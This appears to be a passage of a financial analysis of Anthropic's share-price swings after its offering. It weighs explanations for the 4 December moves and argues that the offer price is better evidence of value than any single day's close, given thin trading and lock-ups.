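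商业侦探社 suggests that investors were moving money from chipmakers to companies that sell AI models. That fits the prices on 4 December, though it partly restates that chipmakers fell and Anthropic rose.

OpenAI's trouble may be the better explanation for that day. If its sales stall because customers prefer Claude, its suppliers lose and Anthropic gains, but if businesses are spending less on AI, Anthropic should suffer too. Investors seem to have believed on 4 December that customers preferred Claude, but they had no figures for Anthropic's autumn sales to check this against.

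### How much the price swings reveal

Anthropic's share price rose 64% from its low in the week of 23 November to the close on 3 December, a period of at most eight trading days. Small changes in expected growth can have large effects on a young company's value, but a 64% rise is still large. An investor who had expected its profits to grow 30% a year for a decade would need to expect almost 37% a year to justify paying 64% more.

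Under the earlier assumptions, the offer price required $387 billion of yearly revenue in five years, a price of $73.85 required about $344 billion, and a price of $121.04 required about $564 billion. No news from those eight days comes close to explaining a $220 billion difference in 2031 sales, so at least one of the two prices was probably far from a reasonable estimate.

Part of the reason is that investors could trade only about a tenth of the issued shares in November. The market price is still a better test of Anthropic's value than the private price in May. But people who think the company is overpriced can bet against it only if they can borrow shares, and most holders are still under lock-up.

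The fall to $73.85 and the recovery are therefore both weak evidence about whether there was a bubble. The offer price deserves more weight than any single day's close because investors bought more than a billion shares at $83 in a falling market, after reading the accounts and with time to compare Anthropic with other companies. The next price based on comparable information will come after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results.
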